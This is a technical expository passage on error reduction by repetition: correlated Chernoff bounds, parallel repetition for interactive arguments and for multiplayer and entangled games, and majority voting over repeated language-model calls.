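Requiring every copy to accept is too strict if an honest prover sometimes fails. With completeness 0.9, an honest prover passes all 20 of 20 copies only 12 per cent of the time. The verifier can instead accept when enough copies accept, as with the earlier algorithm that seldom answered yes. If one copy accepts a true statement with probability at least $a$ and a false one with probability at most $b$, the threshold for $k$ copies is $k(a+b)/2$ acceptances.

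An honest prover plays the copies independently. By Hoeffding's bound, the count falls short of the threshold with probability at most $e^{-k(a-b)^2/2}$. If a cheating prover's verdicts were independent as well, the same bound would limit the chance of reaching the threshold. Both errors would be at most $\eta$ with

$$k = \frac{2\ln(1/\eta)}{(a-b)^2}$$

copies, rounded up. With $a=2/3$ and $b=1/3$ this is the same number as for a majority vote. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, an error of one in a million takes 173 copies.

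But a cheating prover can correlate the verdicts. The tree argument shows only that, for any set $S$ of copies, the probability that every copy in $S$ accepts a false statement is at most $b^{|S|}$. This gives a useful bound for majority voting when $b$ is below 1/4. If at least half of the $k$ copies accept, then some set of $k/2$ copies all accept. There are at most $2^k$ such sets, so the error is at most $2^k b^{k/2} = (4b)^{k/2}$. For $b=1/3$ this bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the error.

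The generalized Chernoff bound, which Goldreich credits to Panconesi and Srinivasan and thinks too little known, closes the gap. Let $X_i$ be 1 if copy $i$ accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let $N$ be the number of copies that accept. For any positive $\lambda$, the factor $e^{\lambda X_i}$ equals $1+(e^\lambda-1)X_i$, because both are 1 when $X_i=0$ and $e^\lambda$ when $X_i=1$. Multiplying these factors out gives one term for every set of copies:

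$$e^{\lambda N} = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\big(1+(e^\lambda-1)X_i\big) = \sum_{S} (e^\lambda-1)^{|S|} \prod_{i\in S} X_i.$$

The average of the last product is the probability that all the copies in $S$ accept, which is at most $b^{|S|}$. None of the coefficients is negative, so

$$E\big[e^{\lambda N}\big] \;\le\; \sum_S \big((e^\lambda-1)\,b\big)^{|S|} = \big(1-b+b\,e^\lambda\big)^k.$$

The right-hand side is the same as it would be for independent verdicts. The rest of the earlier derivation therefore applies unchanged, and the chance of reaching the threshold is again at most $e^{-k(a-b)^2/2}$.

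The proof therefore works without independence, as long as no set of copies is more likely to all be wrong than if the copies were independent. Runs that share a seed do not meet this condition. In the earlier example with one bad seed in ten, two independent runs would both be wrong 6.25 per cent of the time, but two runs with the same seed are both wrong 8.5 per cent of the time.

Goldreich also conjectures that a cheating prover facing a majority rule does best by playing each copy separately. For non-quantum protocols, the tree argument extends to prove this. The extension replaces the product of the $k$ values with the probability that at least $t$ of $k$ independent coins come up heads, where each coin's probability of heads is one of the values. This probability is linear in each value, and the verifier's messages in different copies are independent, so averaging it over those messages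 is the same as averaging each value separately. It never falls when a value rises, so the prover does best by maximizing each value separately. The prover's chance of passing is then exactly what it would be if the copies were independent.

Quantum messages need a different proof because neither side can copy them, so there is no transcript to draw as a tree. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) proves that $k$ parallel copies still have soundness error $s^k$ if all must accept. With a lower threshold, a quantum prover can beat independent play. In 2012, Molina and Watrous described a test that a quantum prover passes at most about 85 per cent of the time, but a prover facing two copies can be certain of passing at least one. The generalized Chernoff bound covers these correlations too, since it needs only the $b^{|S|}$ condition. Wood's *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity*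 (2026) applies it to protocols in which the verifier reads only a small part of the input. With the threshold $k(a+b)/2$, rounded up, these protocols need $k = O(\log(1/\eta)/(a-b)^2)$ copies, where $O$ hides a constant factor, and the number of rounds doesn't change.

### Provers with limited computing power

An interactive argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time. Many cryptographic protocols are interactive arguments, because their security depends on a problem that is too hard for an attacker to solve.

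Sequential repetition still works, since an efficient prover that remembers earlier copies is still efficient. The tree argument becomes useless because it assigns each point the best success probability an unlimited prover could achieve from there, and an unlimited prover might break the cryptography and cheat every time. The tree's value and its $k$-th power are then both 1, even if efficient provers succeed only half the time.

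The failure is real. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, proved in 1997 that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for arguments with three messages, but they also constructed four-message arguments that it does not improve at all. Haitner (2009) pictures the construction with safes. In cryptography the safe is a commitment, a message that fixes a value without revealing it and that its sender can open later. The protocol has four steps:

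1. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover sends back a safe containing a bit.
3. The verifier opens the first safe.
4. The prover opens the second safe, and the verifier accepts if the two bits are equal.

The verifier rejects if the prover returns the verifier's own safe. The commitment must also be non-malleable, meaning nobody can turn a closed safe into a different one with related contents. Someone with a key to the verifier's safe could always match the bit, but a prover without one can only guess, so the soundness error is 1/2.

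When two copies are played in parallel, the prover receives a safe from each verifier and passes it on to the other. Both verifiers open their safes in the third step, so the prover can open both in the fourth. Each verifier then compares the first verifier's bit $b_1$ with the second's bit $b_2$. Both accept if the bits are equal, which happens half the time, so the error is still 1/2 rather than 1/4.

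For $k$ copies, the protocol can ask the prover for $k-1$ safes whose bits, added to the verifier's bit, give an even number. The prover gives each verifier the safes of all the others, so all $k$ verifiers accept with probability 1/2, and otherwise they all reject. This trick is impossible in sequential repetition because the second verifier's safe doesn't exist until the first copy is over.

This construction needs a new protocol for each $k$, with longer messages as $k$ grows. In *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (2007), Pietrzak and Wikström showed that repetition can also fail for a fixed protocol. They gave a single eight-message protocol whose error stays high for every polynomial number of copies.

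### Why the usual proof fails

A proof that repetition works for arguments has to turn any efficient prover $B$ that makes all $k$ verifiers accept with probability $\gamma$ into an efficient prover $A$ that fools a single verifier with probability close to $\gamma^{1/k}$. If $\gamma$ were well above $s^k$, then $A$ would succeed with probability above $s$, which no efficient prover can do.

$A$ assigns the real verifier to one randomly chosen copy and simulates the other $k-1$ verifiers itself. When the real verifier sends a message, $A$ generates messages for the other copies, passes all $k$ messages to $B$, and simulates the rest of the conversation in every copy. If all the verifiers in this trial accept, $A$ sends $B$'s next answer to the real verifier. If not, $A$ rewinds $B$ to its earlier state and tries again with new simulated messages.

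With public coins, $A$ can do this because the real verifier's future messages are random bits, which $A$ can generate itself. With private coins, future messages may depend on coins that the real verifier tossed at the start. To make up a believable continuation of the safe protocol, $A$ would have to open the real verifier's safe. Three-message arguments avoid this problem because the verifier sends only one message, so $A$ has no later ones to make up.

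The number of trials grows as $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the cryptographic key length, $A$ is no longer efficient and there is no contradiction. Bounds for arguments therefore have the form "$s^k$ plus a negligible amount", and past a certain point more copies don't improve the guarantee.

### Stopping at random

In *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, Haitner repairs the proof by changing the verifier. At the end of each of the protocol's $m$ rounds, the verifier stops and accepts with probability $1/(2m)$, and otherwise continues as before. This can help a cheating prover, but the verifier gets through all $m$ rounds without stopping at least half the time, so a soundness error of $\varepsilon$ rises to at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, for example from 1/2 to 3/4. An honest prover is at least as likely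 to succeed as before.

In return, $A$ can always simulate a continuation by assuming that the real verifier stops right after the current round. That copy then sends no further messages, and its verdict is "accept".

This assumption might cause $A$ to err, since $B$ may do worse when that particular copy stops. Haitner shows that the effect is small for most copies. If $B$ nearly always failed whenever any one of many copies stopped, it would rarely succeed at all, because at least one of those copies nearly always stops in an ordinary run.

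The attack on the safe protocol illustrates this. That protocol has two rounds, so each verifier has probability 1/4 of stopping after the first round, before it opens its safe. The attack works only if every verifier opens its safe, and with 20 copies the probability of that is $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent.

The drawback of Haitner's bound is that the error falls slowly. Its logarithm falls in proportion to $k/m^4$, so doubling the number of rounds $m$ requires 16 times as many copies $k$ to reach the same error. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) improves $k/m^4$ to $k/m$. It also notes that proofs with several provers raise nearly the same difficulty, but there the obstacle is that the provers cannot communicate.

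Chung and Liu found another fix in 2010. The verifier encrypts its messages with homomorphic encryption, which lets the honest prover compute an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. $A$ can then use encryptions of zero in place of the real verifier's future messages, because an efficient $B$ cannot tell them apart.

### Quantum provers

All these proofs rewind $B$, which is easy for an ordinary program because its state can be saved and restored. If $B$ is a quantum computer, measuring its answer may destroy the state, and quantum mechanics forbids making a copy beforehand. So for several years it was unclear which of the theorems still hold when the verifier and the messages are classical but the cheating prover is quantum.

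Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, settled the public-coin case in June 2025. For a protocol with $m$ messages and soundness error $s$, they show that $k$ parallel copies have soundness error at most

$$f(s)^{O(k/m^2)} + \text{a negligible amount}, \qquad f(s) \approx 2^{-(1-s)^2}.$$

This is weaker than $s^k$ because the exponent is smaller by a factor of $m^2$ and the base is larger, about 0.84 for $s=1/2$. If the verifier requires only $t$ of the $k$ copies to accept, $t/k-s$ replaces $1-s$ in the formula. For three-message arguments, which may use private coins, the exponent is $O(k)$ and the base approaches the same $f(s)$ as $k$ grows. Bostanci, Qian, Spooner and Yuen had already proved a tighter bound for three messages in 2024, but it does not cover verifiers that require only $t$ of the $k$ copies to accept.

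The proof replaces rewinding with a repair procedure, which brings $B$ to a state that differs from the original but is almost as likely to succeed. That state might still store the real verifier's message, and $B$ could be designed to fail when the message comes up again. Huang and Kalai prevent this by sending $B$ more dummy messages than its memory can hold. They left open private-coin protocols with more than three messages, where the 1997 counterexample means the protocol has to be changed first.

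*Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (Brakerski, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) solved that case with Chung and Liu's encryption. The result applies to any private-coin argument with polynomially many rounds whose soundness error against efficient quantum provers is at most $\varepsilon$ plus a negligible amount. Assuming homomorphic encryption that quantum computers cannot break, $k$ parallel copies of the encrypted protocol have soundness error at most $\varepsilon^k$ plus a negligible amount, for any polynomial $k$. If the verifier requires only $t$ or more copies to accept, the error is at most the probability of $t$ or more heads in $k$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$, plus a negligible amount. Neither bound depends on the number of rounds, and both improve on what was known even for classical provers.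 Repeating the original protocol without encryption can still fail.

Part of the proof deals with a prover whose failures are correlated. $A$ cannot see the real verifier's private verdict, so it uses the other verdicts as a guide. Suppose that $B$ fools all ten verifiers with probability 0.01, and otherwise fools all but one, picked at random. When the other nine verifiers accept, the real one accepts only about 9 per cent of the time. But $A$ can use the same $B$ to attack nine copies, by playing the tenth verifier itself and ignoring its verdict. The other nine all accept with probability 0.109. If the copies were independent, a prover that succeeded against ten with probability 0.01 would succeed against nine with probability only about 0.016. So whenever the correlations are this bad, $A$ drops a copy and has a stronger attack on a smaller problem. This step goes back to Canetti, Halevi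 and Steiner.

The theorem has an immediate use in checking quantum computations. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP: the proof is a quantum state, and a quantum computer checks it. Brakerski and colleagues obtain short arguments for QMA with a constant number of rounds and negligible completeness and soundness errors, assuming only quantum homomorphic encryption. Such encryption exists if certain noisy linear equations are hard for quantum computers to solve. Earlier constructions with the same properties also needed indistinguishability obfuscation, a much stronger assumption.

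## Repeating a proof with several provers

A verifier can also question two or more provers who cannot communicate with one another. In the simplest case, there are two provers, Alice and Bob, and a single round. The verifier draws a pair of questions $(x,y)$ from a known distribution, sends $x$ to Alice and $y$ to Bob, and accepts or rejects their answers by a fixed rule. Complexity theorists call this a game and the provers players, who win if the verifier accepts. The value of the game is the players' highest possible probability of winning if they agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate afterwards. Sharing random numbers doesn't help them, because some fixed choice of the numbers does at least as well as the average.

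These games matter for the theory of NP because of the PCP theorem. One form of the theorem, stated in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026), gives a polynomial-time way to turn a logical formula into a two-player game. The game has value 1 if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and at most 0.99 otherwise. Parallel repetition can lower the 0.99 while keeping the game to one round, because each player receives all their questions at once.

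### Feige's game

With one prover, the value of several parallel copies is the product of their separate values. In 1991 Feige constructed a two-player game whose value does not fall when two copies are played in parallel. The verifier gives each player a random bit. Each player answers with a player and a bit, and they win if both give the same answer and the named player received that bit.

The value of one copy is 1/2. The players can reach it by always naming Alice, so that Bob has to guess her bit. They cannot do better. Suppose first that one of them names the same player whatever bit arrives. To win, both must then name that player, and the other player has to guess the named player's bit, which succeeds half the time. Otherwise, each names Alice on one of the two bits and Bob on the other. They then name the same player for only two of the four possible pairs of bits, so they again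 win at most half the time.

In two copies, let Alice receive $x_1$ and $x_2$, and Bob $y_1$ and $y_2$. They play as follows:

| | Answer in copy 1 | Answer in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "Alice", $x_1$ | "Bob", $x_1$ |
| Bob | "Alice", $y_2$ | "Bob", $y_2$ |

Both players name Alice in copy 1, where her bit is $x_1$, and Bob in copy 2, where his bit is $y_2$. They win both copies if $x_1=y_2$, which happens with probability 1/2, and lose both otherwise. For example, if Alice receives 0 and 1 and Bob receives 1 and 0, both answer "Alice, 0" in copy 1 and "Bob, 0" in copy 2, and they win both. No strategy can do better, because winning both copies requires winning the first, which has probability at most 1/2.

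Each copy requires a player to guess a bit. Although the verifier's four bits are independent, the strategy makes the two guesses succeed or fail together, so the players win both copies with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. Even the weaker condition behind the generalized Chernoff bound therefore fails.

The tree argument for one prover fails here because Alice doesn't see Bob's question. Whether her answer is good depends on that question, and she has to give the same answer whatever it is. But she and Bob can use a question from one copy to coordinate their answers in another.

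The players can pair up the copies and win all $n$ of them with probability at least $2^{-n/2}$ when $n$ is even. The verifier therefore needs about 40 copies to reduce the error to one in a million, even if the players have no better strategy. If failures were independent, 20 copies would be enough.

### The value still falls exponentially

Raz proved in 1998 that the value of every two-player game with value below 1 falls exponentially as copies are added. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, shortened the proof and gave an explicit bound. If one copy has value $v$, and Alice and Bob choose their answers from sets of sizes $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal B|$, then $n$ copies have value at most

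$$\left(1-\frac{(1-v)^3}{6000}\right)^{n/\log(|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|)}.$$

The logarithm is to base 2, so it equals the combined length of the two answers in bits. For Feige's game this length is 4 bits, and the bound guarantees an error of at most one in a million after about 2.65 million copies. Holenstein did not try to find the best constant.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of winning all the copies is a product of conditional probabilities. Fix a strategy for the $n$ copies, and let $W$ be the event that the players win some chosen $m$ of them. The aim is to find another copy that they win with probability at most $v+\varepsilon$ given $W$, for a small $\varepsilon$. Adding that copy to the chosen ones and repeating the argument shrinks the product.

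Such a copy exists because $W$ reveals little about most of the others. If $W$ has probability 1/1,000, learning that it happened provides about ten bits of information. Ten bits spread over 1,000 other copies cannot change the distribution of the questions by much in most of them. A lemma of Raz's implies that the distribution of a copy's question pair changes by at most 0.1 on average, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event.

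The players could exploit a copy that $W$ made much easier. Given fresh questions $x$ and $y$ for a single game, they would pretend that these belong to that copy in a repeated game where $W$ has happened. To do so, they have to invent the rest of the repeated game without communicating:

1. Using shared random numbers, they both produce the same questions and answers for the $m$ won copies.
2. For each remaining copy apart from the one with the fresh questions, a shared coin toss selects one player, and both produce the same question for that player.
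3. Each player privately fills in the questions that are still missing from their own list.
4. Both apply the strategy for $n$ copies to their complete lists, and use its answers for the copy with the fresh questions.

If the invented lists have nearly the right distribution, the players win the single game almost as often as they win that copy given $W$. They win the single game with probability at most $v$, so they win that copy given $W$ with probability at most $v+\varepsilon$.

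Both players must produce the same record in the first two steps, which is difficult because its distribution may depend on both fresh questions, and Alice knows only $x$ and Bob only $y$. Information bounds show that for most copies the two distributions they would use are close, and Holenstein's sampling method then makes them agree most of the time. The players read the same random list of entries, each with a possible record and a number between 0 and 1. Each player takes the first record whose probability under their own distribution exceeds the number beside it. If the two distributions differ by 0.1, they choose the same record at least 82 per cent of the time.

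### Why the length of the answers matters

The record has to include the answers in the won copies. Whether the players win a copy depends on both answers, and each answer may depend on all of that player's questions, so knowing only that they won would make Alice's missing questions depend on Bob's. Once the answers are recorded, the condition of winning is replaced by a separate requirement for each player. Alice's questions must make her strategy give her recorded answers, and Bob's must do the same for his. Each player can then fill in their own missing questions alone.

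Every recorded answer may reveal something about the remaining questions, so longer answers make the other copies look less fresh. Holenstein's error term shows the cost:

$$\varepsilon = 15\sqrt{\frac{m\log(|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|)+\log(1/\Pr[W])}{n-m}}.$$

The argument stops working once $\varepsilon$ is no longer small compared with $1-v$, after about $n(1-v)^2/(3000\log(|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|))$ copies. Each of these copies multiplies the probability by at most $(1+v)/2$. In Feige's game, the proof uses only one copy in 48,000.

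The bound improves when the verifier's rule allows few ways to win. In Feige's game, the players win only if they both name Alice or both name Bob, so someone who knows both questions needs only one bit to record a winning pair of answers. A refinement by Holenstein, building on work by Parnafes, Raz and Wigderson, therefore replaces the 4 in the exponent with 1. With this change, about 663,000 copies are enough to guarantee that the chance of winning them all is at most one in a million.

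Some dependence on answer length is unavoidable. Yuen (2016) notes in *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* that for every $k$ there is a game with value below 1 whose value is the same for $k$ copies as for one. Feige and Verbitsky found games with $s$ possible answers whose value is at most 3/4 for one copy and at least 1/8 for about $\log s/\log\log s$ copies. The number of copies needed can therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the answers.

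### If the players can exchange a few bits

The theorem still holds, with a weaker bound, if the players exchange a limited number of bits. Instead of exchanging $c$ bits, they could use shared random numbers to guess those bits, and would be right with probability $2^{-c}$. Communication therefore increases their chance of winning by a factor of at most $2^c$. If the value of $n$ copies is at most $2^{-an}$ without communication, it is at most $2^{-an/2}$ when the players exchange $an/2$ bits, which still falls exponentially in $n$.

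That argument may allow far too little communication. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) gives the exact limit for games in which every pair of questions has a winning pair of answers. This limit is the least information that the players must reveal to each other about their questions to win one copy with certainty. If they communicate at a fixed rate below this many bits per copy, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially with the number of copies. At any fixed rate above it, they can make that chance approach 1. Suruga used ChatGPT to discover the result.

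In Feige's game, the players need one bit of communication per copy to be certain of winning. Alice can send her bit to Bob, and both can then name her. Less communication is not enough, because certainty requires at least one player to know the other's bit. The players can therefore win all $n$ copies with $n$ bits of communication, but with $0.99n$ bits their chance of doing so is exponentially small.

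### Three or more players

The standard difficult case for three players is the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 at random and sends one of the three bits to each player. Each player answers with a bit, and the players win if the sum of their answers is even for 000 or odd for the other three cases. Always answering 1 wins in three of the four cases, and no strategy wins in all four, so the value of the game is 3/4. To win in all four, the answers across all the cases would have to add up to an odd number. But each player receives each bit in exactly two cases, so the total counts every answer twice and must be even.

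Raz's method doesn't work here because the questions are too strongly correlated. With two players, revealing one question in each copy is enough to make the remaining questions independent. In the GHZ game, revealing one player's bit leaves the other two bits either always equal or always different, and revealing two bits determines the third.

These are the best bounds for several classes of games with value below 1, where $c$ is a positive constant that may differ between rows and games:

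| Games | Bound on the value of $n$ copies |
|---|---|
| All games with a fixed number of players | one over the inverse Ackermann function of $n$ |
| Three players, one-bit questions | $n^{-c}$ for large $n$ |
| Three players, the GHZ game's four question triples | $e^{-n^c}$ for large $n$ |
| Any number of players, XOR games | $e^{-cn}$ |

The general bound implies that the value approaches zero, but it is useless in practice because the inverse Ackermann function stays below 5 for any number of copies that anyone could play.

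Liu, Lovett and Mittal proved the bound in the third row in *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (February 2026). It holds for every game with these question triples, whatever the possible answers and the rule for winning. Earlier exponential bounds had relied on the rule about the sum of the answers.

Their proof also embeds a single GHZ game in the repeated game. It uses three strings $x$, $y$ and $w$ of $n$ bits, with strings added bit by bit, ignoring carries. The first player gets either $x$ or $x+w$, the second gets either $y$ or $y+w$, and the third gets the sum of the other two players' strings, which is either $x+y$ or $x+y+w$. In any copy where $w$ has a 1, the three bits are distributed exactly as in a single GHZ game, so the players cannot win that copy with probability above the value of a single game. Liu and colleagues show that, given that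 the players have won some copies, their questions still look like a random mixture of such arrangements unless those wins were extremely unlikely. They also prove that the probability of winning more than a fraction $3/4+\varepsilon$ of $n$ GHZ games is at most $e^{-n^c}$, where $c$ depends on $\varepsilon$. A verifier can therefore accept players who lose some copies.

In October 2026 Braverman and Minzer proved exponential decay for all XOR games. In these games, the answers are numbers modulo a prime, and their sum must equal a target that depends on the questions. The GHZ game, an example with the prime 2, had been hard to analyse because the players could always win if they were allowed to answer with complex numbers. In that version, the product of the answers must be 1 for the questions 000 and $-1$ otherwise, and the players win by answering 1 to the question 0 and $i$ to the question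 1, since $i^2=-1$. A method that uses only such products therefore cannot show that the original game has no perfect strategy.

Braverman and Minzer remove the false solutions by replacing each player with two. Both receive the original question. One also receives a number $\alpha$, which is different for each pair, and the other receives $\alpha+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the same for all pairs. The answers must now add up to $\gamma$ times the old target. If a player would have answered $g$ in the original game, the two replacements can answer $-\alpha g$ and $(\alpha+\gamma)g$, which add up to $\gamma g$. The new game is therefore at least as easy to win as the old one, so any upper limit on its value also applies to the old game. Repeated use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality proves such a limit for the new game, and the same steps work for $n$ copies.

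Nobody has proved exponential decay for all three-player games, or even a bound of the form $n^{-c}$. Even for the GHZ question triples, nobody knows whether $e^{-n^c}$ can be improved to $e^{-cn}$ for every winning rule. Liu and colleagues point out that a strong enough theorem for a certain class of multiplayer games would also settle an old question by showing that some problems take Turing machines more than linear time, even with advice for each input length.

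### Players who share entanglement

Players can also share entangled particles before the game. Measuring these particles gives results correlated in ways that shared random numbers cannot reproduce, although the players cannot use them to send messages. In the GHZ game, three players with entangled particles can win every time, so repetition is useless against them. The question is whether repetition works when the highest winning probability with entanglement, $v^*$, is below 1.

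The simple product rule can fail even when the players share entanglement. In a variant of a game by Fortnow, each of two players receives one bit, and the pairs 00, 01 and 10 are equally likely. If both receive 0, exactly one must answer 1. If one receives 1, the other must answer 0. When two copies are played together, each player can answer each copy with the bit they received in the other copy, and the players then win both copies or neither. Holenstein shows that the value is 2/3 for one copy and for two, with or without entanglement.

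Raz's proof relies on the players reconstructing a shared record, but entangled players must also reconstruct a quantum state that may depend on both questions. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, gives an example where the classical information measure misses this dependence. Alice and Bob share two particles in the state

$$\frac{|00\rangle+(-1)^{xy}|11\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

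where $x$ and $y$ are their question bits. The sign changes only if both bits are 1, and each particle on its own looks the same for all questions. The classical measure is therefore zero, which would suggest that the players can prepare the state separately. If they could, they would always win a game in which the sum of their answers must be odd exactly when both questions are 1. But quantum mechanics limits them to about 85 per cent in that game.

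For a long time, theorems covered only special classes of games or required changing the game first. *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games* (Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen, 2015) changes the game by replacing each player's question, with some fixed probability, by a blank, and letting the players win automatically if either receives a blank. This makes a single copy easier to win, but the value of the repeated game then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The change resembles Haitner's repair for interactive arguments, where the verifier sometimes stops early and accepts.

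Yuen proved in 2016 that the value of every unmodified game with $v^*<1$ also approaches zero. The bound for $n$ copies is

$$C\,\frac{s\log n}{(1-v^*)^{17}\,n^{1/4}},$$

where $s$ is the length of the answers in bits and $C$ is a constant that is the same for all games. Halving this bound takes more than 16 times as many copies.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included an exponential theorem for all two-player entangled games. An internal model found the argument and then formalized it in Lean. MathWorld gives the bound as

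$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{(1-v^*)^{13}}{(1-v^*)+\ln(|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|)}\,n\right),$$

with $c$ the same for all games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen writes that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped, but complains that it introduces its central construction without explaining where the idea came from.

The power of 13 makes the guarantee very weak for games that the players nearly always win. Later the same month, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) reduced it to 3, the power in Holenstein's bound for ordinary players. When $v^*$ is 0.9, the guaranteed rate of decay becomes about ten billion times as large, ignoring constants. The improvement comes from a better way for the players to agree on a quantum state when their descriptions of it differ slightly. Jain later proved the cubic bound in a different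 way. Kempe and Regev had shown that no power below 2 can work for all entangled games, so the best possible power is between 2 and 3.

Anthropic published a different proof, *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, which starts from the theorem about games with blanks. It turns any strategy for the original repeated game into a family of strategies for the game with blanks, filling in invented questions where blanks occur. A parameter of the family measures how much of the original correlation between Alice's and Bob's questions survives, and the winning probability is a polynomial in this parameter. The theorem of Bavarian and colleagues bounds the polynomial when the parameter is between 0 and 0.6, and an inequality from complex analysis extends the bound to 1, where the polynomial's value is at least the original strategy's success probability. This proves exponential decay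 for every game with $v^*<1$, but it doesn't give an explicit formula for the rate, as Song's proof does.

All these bounds concern winning every copy. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 includes a threshold version for entangled players, similar to one Rao proved for ordinary players. According to Jain, it limits the probability of winning at least a fraction $v^*+\delta$ of the copies to $e^{-c\delta^5n/L}$, where $L$ is the length of the two answers in bits, or 1 if that is larger. Jain's own version improves the rate by a factor of $1/(1-v^*)^2$ for $\delta$ up to $1-v^*$. If $v^*$ is 0.9, a verifier can therefore accept players who win 95 per cent of the copies, and the probability that cheating players do so still falls exponentially with the number of copies.

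## Asking a language model the same question many times

A call to a language model is much like a run of a randomized algorithm. The prompt is the input, and the random draws that pick the words are the coins. Once the model's weights and the prompt are fixed, the answer depends only on those draws, just as $A(x;r)$ depends only on the coin string $r$ once the input $x$ is fixed. Each of 101 separate calls usually uses fresh coins, but nothing guarantees that a single call is more likely to be right than wrong on a given question.

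### How a model tosses coins

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature. It then draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats with the longer text. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 makes them about 0.55 and 0.45. A different token early in the answer can lead to a different line of reasoning.

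The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, so calls that share a seed are of little use for voting. Each call normally gets a new seed, but calls can lose independence in other ways.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so there is no randomness and a vote over repeated calls is no more accurate than a single call. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. Its main explanation, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. The batch size slightly affects rounding, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. This variation is a poor substitute for independent random choices, since calls sent together may well meet the same load.

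A cache can also remove the benefit of repetition. If a program stores each answer and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated, 101 calls produce 101 copies of the same answer. Many services save time by storing only the model's internal calculations for the prompt, which is harmless because the model still draws the tokens of each answer anew.

Calls also stop being independent when each is shown the others' answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested the effect of sharing answers on 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters. In the first round up to 30 calls answered separately, and in two further rounds each call was shown all the previous answers and could revise its own. With five calls, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, rose from 34.1 to 61.9 per cent. The number of calls made little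 difference to the gain, which was 26.5 points with two calls and 26.6 points with 30. Most of the models had to give their first answer before any reasoning, so much of the improvement probably came from the chance to think again. Groups of 30 were finally one point less accurate than groups of five, perhaps because several calls adopted the same wrong intermediate result.

The majority-vote theorem still applies to such discussions if each whole discussion counts as one run. Separate discussions of the same question are independent, so a vote over their final answers has all the properties of a vote over single calls.

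### The most frequent answer wins

The per-question accuracy $p$ is the probability that one call answers a particular question correctly. If $p$ is above 1/2, the earlier bounds for majority votes apply unchanged, and if it is only higher than the probability of any single wrong answer, those for plurality votes still do.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that makes no mention of correctness. Suppose that a model can give $m$ different answers to a question, and that the most frequent one is ahead of the next by a margin $\gamma$ in probability. A vote over $t$ calls then returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

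$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-t\gamma^2/2}.$$

If the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra calls make the error more certain. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds how quickly this happens. If the right answer has probability $p$ on each call and some wrong answer has a larger probability $q$, a vote over $t$ calls returns the right answer with probability at most $e^{-t(\sqrt q-\sqrt p)^2}$.

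*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a fact-checking question on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the right answer in 34 per cent of calls and one particular wrong answer in 56 per cent. The bound implies that a vote over 260 calls is right less than once in a thousand times.

Voting became popular for language models because the most frequent answer is often correct. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 answers to each question and returned the most frequent one, a method they called self-consistency. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5 per cent for a single answer at temperature zero to 74.4 per cent for voting at temperature 0.7. The smallest model they tested, UL2-20B, gained only 3.2 points on the same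 problems.

They argued that voting works because correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1 per cent, no better than counting the votes equally, because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

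### Ninety per cent easy, ten per cent hard

Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 90 per cent of them its per-question accuracy is 0.9, and on the other 10 per cent it is 0.3. One call is right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$, so it errs 16 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only this average might treat every vote as an independent trial with accuracy 0.84. The last column of the table shows what that person would predict:

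| Votes | Error on easy questions | Error on hard questions | Error on all questions | Predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 78.4% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 97.4% | 9.7% | 0.01% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 99.999% | 10.0% | 1 in $10^{15}$ |

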